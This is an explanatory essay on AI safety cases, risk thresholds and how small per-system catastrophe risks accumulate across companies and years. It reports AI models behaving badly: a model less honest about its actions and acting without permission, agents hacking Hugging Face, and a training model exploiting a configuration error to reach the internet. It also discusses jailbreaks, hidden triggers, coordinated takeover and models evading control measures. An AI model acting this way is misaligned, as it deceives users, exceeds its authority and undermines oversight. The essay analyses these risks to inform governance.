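# Safety cases for a single AI system and limits on the total risk from all AI developers

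## What are a safety case, a risk threshold and a risk budget?

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear power, railways and petrochemical plants require one before they license a facility, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The first formal use was in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, researchers, governments and developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Each safety case covers one system, but the public bears the combined risk from all developers' systems for as long as anyone runs them. Limiting the risk from each system does not by itself limit this total.

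Suppose five companies each want to release a powerful new model. Each gives the government a safety case concluding that its system has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the reviewers find no fault in any of them. The government still could not tell from the documents alone how safe the country is. To combine the five figures, it would first need to know what each 0.1% refers to: how bad an event counts as a catastrophe, what period the figure covers, and whether it includes everything the company runs or only the new model.

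### What a safety case contains

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, takes its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for its contractors. The standard defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and must conclude that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

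A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues define it, must support a claim about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Showing that the design follows a standard, or that engineers ran the best available tests, is not sufficient on its own. In their sketch of a safety case for an imaginary frontier model, "safe enough" means that the model has a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

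AISI expects the evidence in a safety case to include experiments, conceptual and mathematical reasoning about why a safety method works, facts about the developer's organisation, and the failure of a well-motivated "red team" (people whose job is to break the safeguards) to find a way through. This evidence becomes a safety case only when an argument connects it to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come to the subject from safety engineering, complain that AI researchers sometimes skip this step. They cite a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

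The environment is the setting in which the safety case's argument holds. In Buhl and colleagues' imaginary example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected abuse to staff. If the company published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone could run a copy at home without this monitoring, and the safety case would no longer apply.

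An evaluator, which may be a regulator, an auditor or an industry committee, judges the safety case. The evaluator starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof lies with the developer. Safety cases have a long history, but how well they work is less certain than that history suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics say they give false assurance.

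### A definition with a number in it

The defence wording contains no probability and no period of time. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds both. It defines a safety case as a developer's argument that its system, once deployed in a specific setting, has an estimated probability of causing a catastrophe during a deployment window that is below an acceptable threshold. The paper gives 0.1% only as an example of a threshold, and the minister's five companies use that figure.

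Each term in the definition affects what the 0.1% means. The "system" is larger than a model: Clymer and colleagues describe a macrosystem made up of AI models, ordinary software and people. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. So the 0.1% is meant to cover every copy the developer runs within that deployment, rather than one conversation or one customer.

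The deployment window is the period during which the system operates in its setting. To extend it, a developer must undergo a new assessment, partly because users and models may behave differently after release. The definition does not specify how long the window lasts. Buhl and colleagues tie the expiry of their imaginary case to technical progress instead of a date. They allow for one year of expected gains from better prompting and "scaffolding", the software built around a model to extend its abilities, and for some further training. Once progress has used up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

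A catastrophe is devastation of a stated severity, and Clymer and colleagues suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They count a system as the cause if the event would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI that belongs to the macrosystem or originates from it. "Originates from it" presumably covers stolen copies. Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for "catastrophic" about ten times higher or more, at tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. Two of the minister's companies could therefore both report 0.1% without anyone noticing that they mean quite different events.

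### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The 0.1% is a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a threshold needs a value for each. For example, a regulator might set a maximum number of percentage points by which a new model may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given sum in damage.

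A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. For example, a company might require stricter safeguards for a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Ability is easier to test than risk, but it is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how competent and determined they are, and how well society has prepared.

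A compute threshold is even less directly tied to risk. It is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check how much computation was used, and a developer can forecast it before training begins. But the amount indicates danger only because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, and capability to trigger safeguards.

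They think risk thresholds are the right measure in principle but are too unreliable, for now, to settle decisions alone. There is little data on AI accidents, so risk estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgement, and a company that wants to release a model has reason to prefer a low estimate. They therefore propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the same analysis suggests which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

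The minister would usually have less information than in the example, where five safety cases each state a probability of 0.1%. A safety case that rests on the claim that a model stays below the developer's capability thresholds may contain no probability. Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of the analyses in AI safety cases of this kind are qualitative. Buhl and colleagues require the developer to justify the thresholds and to explain why a model that stays below them poses no unacceptable risk, but the justification need not be quantitative.

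### The unit of a limit

A risk threshold is meaningless without a unit. A limit of one chance in a thousand per hour of use would be reckless for almost any technology, but many people might consider the same limit strict if it covered a whole century. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year, and in both cases the unit largely determines how demanding the limit is.

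Koessler and colleagues write that a risk threshold for AI would have to specify, among other things, which harmful scenarios it covers and over what period. A limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than a limit for every kind of harm, and likewise the limit should be stricter when the period is shorter. They think twelve months would suit the business cycle of AI companies, but add that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a limit covering only one year would miss it.

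A risk threshold also has to specify the territory it covers. A nuclear regulator can consider only the people within a set distance of a power station. Frontier AI companies serve customers all over the world, and a cyberattack can strike any connected system, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that the territory for AI may have to be unrestricted. Some of the risk to the minister's country therefore comes from systems whose developers never sent her a safety case.

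A risk limit can apply to each system, to each company or to all companies together. Under a limit per system, a company with six models may use the full allowance six times. A limit per company would cover all six models together but wouldn't limit the number of companies. Only a limit on all companies together accounts for both the number of systems and the number of companies. Buhl and colleagues' figure of one in ten million per year and Clymer and colleagues' figure of 0.1% per deployment window both apply to a single system. The first is far stricter, since the two would allow the same yearly risk only if the deployment window lasted about ten thousand years. Neither figure limits how many systems may each use it.

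### Two meanings of "lifetime"

Writers on AI risk often ask for a limit over a "lifetime", which can mean two different periods. One is the service life of a single system, from its first deployment to its retirement, and safety engineers usually mean this one. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that engineers start when development begins and maintain until decommissioning. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for narrowing it to decisions about deployment. A service life may contain several deployment windows, so a model used for eighteen months under six-month windows would need three assessments.

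The other meaning is the whole period during which society lives with such systems. This period continues after a company retires a model, because a successor usually replaces it, often a more capable one, and other companies keep running their own systems. Even if a developer keeps every system within a strict limit for its service life, that does not determine how much risk society runs over thirty years of successive systems. Below, "service life" means the time one system is in use, and "period of exposure" means the time during which society has such systems at all.

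### Total risk and the risk budget

The minister wants to know the total risk, which is the probability that any developer's AI systems cause at least one catastrophe over a stated period. An industry-wide limit is a ceiling on that probability. A safety framework, by contrast, is one developer's published policy on which risks it tracks and what it will do when its models reach stated thresholds. It applies to all of that developer's frontier systems and to no other developer's.

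Some researchers already estimate risk for society as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views, with 272 participants. Assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 5% for all 24 risks they considered and above 10% for five of them. These estimates are opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that biases may have inflated them. They also found that the estimates agreed with forecasting platforms only to within about a factor of ten. The figures do not give a total risk, because each covers one category and the categories may overlap. They are far higher than a company's 0.1%, but that alone does not show that the company's figure is wrong, because the experts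 were judging five years of AI from every source and the company was judging one system for one window.

A risk budget here means the share of an industry-wide risk limit that one developer may use. Engineers also use the term within a single system. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, divides a system's allowable risk B among its datasets, hardware and models. The three allowances add up to B, and the system's actual risk must not exceed B. In both uses, someone must set the total before dividing it.

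British defence procurement has a comparable arrangement. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), contractors' safety cases support an overarching case for the whole acquisition. Contractors must define the interfaces between cases, and a named person at the ministry is accountable for the result. By contrast, the minister's five safety cases have no overarching case.

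People also use "risk budget" to mean a ceiling that a company sets on its own risk. This is easy to confuse with a company's share of an industry-wide limit, because both may be expressed as a single percentage for one company. When developers share a limit, a larger share for one leaves less for the rest. A self-imposed ceiling is just the amount of risk that a company is prepared to impose, so a competitor can choose a higher one without reducing anyone else's allowance.

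## Why does a safety case cover one system for a limited time?

A safety case can cover only what its evidence covers, and for AI most of that evidence comes from tests of one system in one setting. The results may not hold even for the system's immediate successor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in both respects, in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI scrapped the new model's release within a month of launching GPT-6 Astra. A safety case that relied on GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour would have been wrong about GPT-6.1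 Astra.

How much the setting matters depends on the argument. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments open to a developer into four kinds:

- Inability: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system would not cause one even if it could, because it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
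- Deference: AI advisers whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of human experts vouch for the system.

An inability argument still holds when the setting changes. But Clymer and colleagues expect that developers will no longer be able to make this argument as models improve, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers would then use control arguments, which apply only where the restrictions are in force and the model's weights are secure. Safety cases are therefore likely to depend more on their setting as AI becomes more capable.

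Trustworthiness arguments have a related weakness, because the public uses a system far more than its testers do. Users may collectively put more effort than the evaluators into finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Some dangerous inputs may also be too rare to turn up in testing. If one conversation in a hundred million triggered catastrophic behaviour, a test of a million conversations would have about a 1% chance of including one, but about ten would occur in a billion conversations with the public.

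A developer can also vouch only for what it controls. Buhl and colleagues assign the duty to write a safety case to the company that develops the frontier system, not to "downstream" companies that build products on it. The frontier developer still has to make assumptions about those companies. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest it might assume that companies allowed to fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) will follow the terms of service. The developer has to justify each assumption, and outside auditors could check some of them, for instance by trying to break into the developer's servers.

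A developer knows much less about its competitors' systems than about its own. In 2026, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it had to make this decision without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position could not honestly include its competitors' systems in its own safety case.

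### How the evidence goes out of date

A safety case can also become wrong even if the developer changes nothing. According to Clymer and colleagues, an inability argument must include the claim that the system will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, even as it learns and other people modify it.

New software around the model is one reason to doubt that claim. Prompting existing models to reason in steps made them substantially more capable, and Clymer and colleagues expect more such advances. The developer's red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every dangerous task before release, so somebody else may find it later. A system may also learn during use. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that cannot help to develop a biological weapon when evaluators test it. If the developer then keeps training it on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it may work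 out the missing steps.

They suggest two ways to deal with improvements made after a system's release. The developer can demonstrate a margin of safety by testing the system on easier versions of a dangerous task. If it fails even those, modest improvements should not make it dangerous. For example, there is no need to worry that better prompting will make GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, a threat. Alternatively, the developer can follow progress outside the company and withdraw the system if it becomes dangerous.

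Evaluators can use the margin to choose roughly how long the window should be. Suppose that they score a dangerous ability from 0 to 100, that real harm becomes feasible at 70, and that a new model scores 40. If better prompting and scaffolding add five points a month, the margin lasts six months, and a cautious evaluator would approve a shorter period. Few dangerous abilities have a scale this neat, and the rate of improvement is a forecast. Buhl and colleagues apply the same principle when they allow for a year of expected gains.

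A developer can withdraw a system only while it keeps the weights to itself. Once it has published them, a time limit on the safety case has little practical effect, and the original safety margin has to cover every improvement that anyone might make later.

### Where the macrosystem ends

The "one system" in a safety case is the whole macrosystem that a developer proposes to deploy. Clymer and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. First, the developer describes the macrosystem and the decision it wants approved, such as giving 1,000 trial users access through a chat window. Second, it breaks the general claim that there will be no catastrophe into specific claims, such as that the weights will stay on the company's servers. Third, it justifies the assumptions about the setting. Fourth, it divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one copy of GPT-4 together with the models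 that monitor its outputs. Fifth, it estimates the risk from each subsystem acting alone. Sixth, it estimates the risk from subsystems acting together.

The fifth step shows why it is natural for a safety case to extend no further than one company. Clymer and colleagues reject the simplest estimate, which treats the subsystems as independent, partly because a developer that sees a failed attempt can react before the next one. Under that estimate, if each of *n* subsystems has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 copies and a 1% chance for each, a catastrophe would be nearly certain. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it detects one clear and competent attempt, and restores them only after the evaluator has approved the safety case again.

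Under that policy a catastrophe happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Let *s* be the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* the probability that the developer catches it. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and another may follow. The first attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the second with probability *s*(1 − *s* − *c*), and so on. However many attempts follow, the sum cannot exceed

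*s* / (*s* + *c*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 19% chance of detection, the chance that one succeeds before any is detected is 5%, whether the developer runs a thousand copies or a million. This figure assumes that attempts begin, so the developer would multiply it by the probability that any system makes a competent attempt. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work. They suggest correcting for this by allowing the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

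All of this depends on the developer being able to shut down every system in the calculation, and it can shut down only its own models. Clymer and colleagues define the deployment setting as the environment that the macrosystem interacts with, including users and online services. A competitor's model therefore seems to belong to the deployment setting, which means it enters the safety case as an assumption, if at all.

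The sixth step, on subsystems acting together, also concerns one developer's systems. Many copies might launch cyberattacks at once, before staff could tighten the safeguards. Systems embedded in hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop working. A large group of copies might pool their knowledge and do something none could do alone. Testing for such behaviour is hard even within one company. Clymer and colleagues note that it would be difficult to train a thousand systems to coordinate the takeover of a mock AI company. The six steps don't cover interactions between different companies' systems.

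Company policy can have the same limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to the covered models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where models might circumvent oversight.

### Renewal, monitoring and revocation

Clymer and colleagues compare the reassessment at the end of a deployment window to the renewal of certificates in other industries, such as nuclear power. Renewal lets the evaluator take account of new jailbreaks and better scaffolding. It also means that approval lapses if nobody acts, rather than continuing until someone finds a reason to withdraw it. To keep the approval, the developer has to persuade the evaluator again, and the evaluator can refuse simply because the argument is no longer convincing.

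A serious fault could appear in the second week of a window that lasts several months, so Clymer and colleagues want auditors, ideally from outside the company, to check throughout the window whether the safety case still holds. If new evidence invalidates it, the regulator should revoke the approval immediately.

OpenAI already has some of the tools needed for a quick stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that pass suspicious activity to investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI later built a control room that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These measures make revocation technically feasible for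 systems on OpenAI's own servers, but they don't give anyone outside the company the authority to order it.

An evaluator may also miss a danger because the developer left it out of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the evaluator read the two together, as if the system were on trial. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the method and rejected it. They are right about the history, but that doesn't settle whether experts arguing against a system would find dangers that its developer had missed or chosen not to mention.

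Safety engineers also deal with outdated evidence by revising the safety case continuously. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write that a safety case for something as complex as AI is rarely static. They describe a "living, dynamic approach" in which the argument changes with new evidence and with what engineers learn about the system's performance in use. If users discover a new jailbreak, for example, the developer would revise the claims that depend on resistance to jailbreaks without waiting for the renewal date.

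Feakins and colleagues criticise a different proposal, by Clymer and colleagues, for working against this flexibility. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn safety arguments into fixed rules where they can. One example is Anthropic's commitment to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. Feakins and colleagues consider such rules rigid, whereas a safety case is meant to let the argument fit the system and its context. However, fixed rules are easier to enforce, and Clymer and colleagues want each rule to state the argument behind it so that a regulator could tell when that argument no longer holds.

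A safety case still needs periodic renewal even if the developer revises it continuously. Otherwise, the developer could keep an excellent safety case up to date for years without any outsider having a set occasion to refuse permission. Continuous revision would also make the document more useful to the evaluator at each renewal.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think a safety case limited to deployment starts too late, and they use aircraft engines to explain why. Engineers test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but the argument that an engine is safe rests mainly on decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. In their view, many safety cases for frontier AI amount to a claim that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

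A safety case that started earlier would cover choices that later tests cannot undo, such as removing material about biological weapons from the training data, or rejecting a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument of this kind for the dangers of biological and similar weapons and of deceptive models. For each danger, they draw evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

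The same criticism applies to work connected with the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers there have published safety case templates that build on Clymer and colleagues' arguments, including one for showing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Feakins and colleagues list that template among works that discuss only deployment or cover development only briefly. They also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others.

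The top claim in Habli and colleagues' safety case pattern for an AI system is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". Two claims support it, that the system stays safe within its defined operating conditions and that it stays safe outside them. The second is important for AI that people can use in unexpected ways. Engineers then identify hazardous situations and set safety requirements for each. The two York papers share an author, Ibrahim Habli, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

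Clymer and colleagues ask for monitoring after release and say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the argument should rest on design. Frontier AI is less like an aircraft engine than Feakins and colleagues' comparison suggests, because developers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from how they trained it. They themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such systems. Good decisions during development are worth documenting, but for now an evaluator would still have to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

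A safety case covers a limited time because it is used to decide whether one system may operate in a particular setting for the next few months. It leaves out most of what happened before the tests and how risk accumulates over successive periods. A case from design to decommissioning would cover more of a system's life, but it would still concern one system, or a group of systems that someone manages together. Habli and colleagues allow a broader case to contain several separate arguments, such as a case for an aviation navigation service with one AI system on the ground and another in the air. This works if someone is responsible for the whole service, but nobody has that role for five competing AI companies.

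### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes beginning the safety argument before deployment. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

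OpenAI's guidelines cover a training run, which is narrower in scope than Clymer and colleagues' macrosystem and comes at an earlier stage. The documentation should cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

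The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the review procedure, another member of staff must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent. The team in charge of the training run has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. This procedure resembles Clymer and colleagues' risk case and their rule on revocation, except that the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the developer. The guidelines do provide for auditors with enough access to check the claims.

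OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the reviews beyond training. It divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The model's setting changes at each stage. During research, the company tries to keep models off the live internet. Once employees use a model for practical work, it can reach much more of the internet, as well as the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour, system-level protections and live monitoring.

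Events that autumn showed how quickly the assumptions behind one stage can fail. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Any safety case that assumed the model was completely isolated would have become invalid that day, even if it had not yet expired.

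The stage-by-stage reviews address part of the York criticism, because OpenAI now asks for evidence during training as well as before release. But they also divide the argument into stages, which Feakins and colleagues warn against. How well the reviews work will depend partly on whether reviewers at one stage re-examine decisions from the stage before. The final judgement stays within OpenAI's structure, where an internal advisory group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

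OpenAI has since suggested an industry-wide rule that ties renewal to capability instead of a date. Under the proposal, as InfoCom describes it, companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The main measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Such gains can make a safety case out of date after release, so a rule based mainly on perplexity might not require a new assessment when one was needed.

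## How do small risks add up over time and across companies?

Every renewal and every new model brings another safety case, and each case may allow up to another 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the minister's five companies each submit four safety cases a year for ten years, one for every three-month deployment window, and she approves all 200. If each system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during its window, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is about 18%.

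That figure assumes that the risks are independent, meaning the outcome of one case would not change the estimate for another. This assumption is almost certainly false for AI systems, but it is a useful starting point because the arithmetic is simple and shows how much the number of cases matters.

### From one safety case to two hundred

It is easiest to begin with the chance that nothing goes wrong. A system with a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe gets through its window safely with probability 1 − *p*. Two independent systems both get through with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

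1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.001 and *n* at 200, the chance of no catastrophe is 81.9%, so the chance of at least one is 18.1%. Adding up the 200 risks gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two catastrophes twice. The two methods give nearly the same result when the total is small, such as 1.98% and 2% for the 20 cases in a single year.

The risk looks much smaller to a company that counts only its own systems. Each of the five developers submits 40 cases in ten years, and its systems have about a 3.9% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. The chance across all five companies is 18%.

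The minister can also use the same formula to find the limit for each case that would keep the total at 1%. She needs the value of *p* for which 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ equals 0.01, which is about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. This is twenty times stricter than the limit she started with. Dividing 1% by 200 gives nearly the same result. The shares don't have to be equal, but if some cases are allowed more than 0.005%, others must be allowed less.

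*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies this formula to a world in which *E* actors each have the means to end civilisation and a probability *P* per year of using them. Civilisation then survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the chance of disaster reaches one half after roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. In the minister's scenario, with 20 cases a year at 0.1% each, that period is about 35 years. Doubling either the number of companies or the risk of every case would halve it.

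Sotos' upper estimate of *E*, the number of people who could misuse genetic techniques, is based on the roughly 180,000 authors who had published at least five papers on them in eight years. With that many actors, civilisation has an even chance of lasting a century only if each actor's yearly probability of ending it is about one in 26 million. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, but if they publish their models' weights, the number of people whose actions matter could become very large.

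A single safety case may also contain several risks that nobody has added together. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use their safety frameworks to judge each risk separately, and rules for combining the risks are often missing or implicit. A company that accepted a 0.1% risk each from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control could be accepting a total risk of almost 0.3% per safety case. The minister would have to check for this before putting any company's figure into the formula.

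### How many safety cases should a government expect?

Four cases per company per year is a low estimate if every release needs one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's evaluations, dates from February 2026. By 2 October, Anthropic (2026) had added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to its Transparency Hub, a public page that summarises its models. In between, it introduced Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one system card. That makes at least nine releases in eight months. If five companies each released one model a month, the minister would receive 600 cases in ten years. At a risk of 0.1% each, the total risk would be 45%.

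Many of these releases don't add a new danger, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A stricter count would include only models that set a capability record. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists four reasoning models that set a record on its capabilities index between September 2024 and April 2025, three from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. That is about six a year for the whole industry, or 60 in ten years. If each carried a 0.1% risk, the total would be about 6%.

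The strict count probably leaves out too much, since a model can be dangerous without setting a record. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models, so a weaker model is not necessarily safer. Neither count includes renewals for models already in use. Two hundred cases in a decade is plausible, but the number could be several times lower or higher, depending heavily on what the government decides to count.

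### What the individual figures leave open

Suppose now that the minister knows the risk of each case but has no idea how the cases are related. She can still put limits on the total. It cannot be lower than the largest single risk, because that one system could cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. Nor can it be higher than the sum of all the risks. In symbols, if the cases have risks *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

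max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ total risk ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ.

The upper limit on the total risk is the sum of the individual risks, or 100% if the sum is higher. For 200 systems that each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a decade, the total lies between 0.1% and 20%. It would be 0.1% if all 200 systems failed in the same circumstances, and 20% if no two could fail in the same decade. If the failures were independent, it would be 18%, which is close to the top of the range.

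Better evidence about each system would not narrow this range. Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and that statistical tests then establish an upper bound on a system's failure rate. Their method covers a system's own errors but not deliberate attacks. Certifying 200 systems at 0.1% each would guarantee only that the total risk from such errors is no higher than 20%. To narrow the range, the minister needs to know what the systems have in common.

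Suppose all five companies rely on the same assumption, such as that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. There is a 99% chance that the assumption is right, in which case none of the systems is dangerous. If it is wrong, each of the 200 cases carries a 10% risk. The average risk per case is still 0.1% (1% of 10%). But the total risk is about 1%, because at least one catastrophe is almost certain if the assumption is wrong.

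| | Independent risks | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per case | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 18% | 1% |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected number if there is at least one | 1.1 | 20 |

The last two rows assume that the companies carry on after the first catastrophe. Both worlds then have the same expected number of catastrophes, but the shared assumption concentrates them in a few very bad futures. A Gresham College lecture (2026) compares correlated risks to a line of dominoes. The first domino is no more likely to be pushed than before, but if it is, they all fall. Whether 1% is better than 18% depends partly on how much worse it would be to suffer many disasters together. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, derive conditions under which a stronger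 correlation between two risks makes the overall situation more catastrophic.

Sotos writes that if *P* varies around its average, civilisation's prospects can only be worse than his formula suggests. This is true when some actors are more dangerous than others. If one of the minister's 200 cases carried a 20% risk and the rest carried none, the average would still be 0.1%, but the total would rise from 18% to 20%. The claim is false when the uncertainty is about something that affects all the actors together, such as the shared assumption. The minister therefore needs to know whether the companies' risks differ or whether all their estimates may be wrong for the same reason.

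The fall from 18% to 1% also depends on keeping the average at 0.1%. The companies may instead have overlooked the shared assumption, so that their 0.1% is correct only if it holds. The total is then 18% in the 99% of cases where the assumption holds and nearly 100% otherwise, or about 19% overall. Discovering a shared weakness in this case raises the minister's estimate of the total risk, even though correlation lowers the total when the average stays fixed.

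Shared errors do even more damage within a single safety case, because developers often rely on several safeguards that would all have to fail. Clymer and colleagues describe an AI agent whose actions other models check, so that three models would have to misbehave before a catastrophe could happen. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If the same jailbreak defeats all three, they fail together 1% of the time, ten thousand times as often. Correlation therefore makes layered safeguards more likely to fail together, even though it lowers the chance that at least one of many companies' systems fails, on which the total risk across companies depends.

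Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to list the possible causes of joint failure and argue that each is unlikely. Their list includes similar training data, a hidden trigger planted in several models, and models that behave well only until they see an opportunity to act together. They concede that it is hard to know whether such a list is complete. Joint failure can also affect more than one company's systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how to insure AI agents, names universal jailbreaks as a weakness that could disrupt all agents within a short time.

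### Constant and falling risk

Ten years is an arbitrary cutoff. With a constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the cumulative risk would be about 10% after ten years, 50% after 69 years and 99% after five centuries. Any constant annual risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough period, though a smaller one takes longer.

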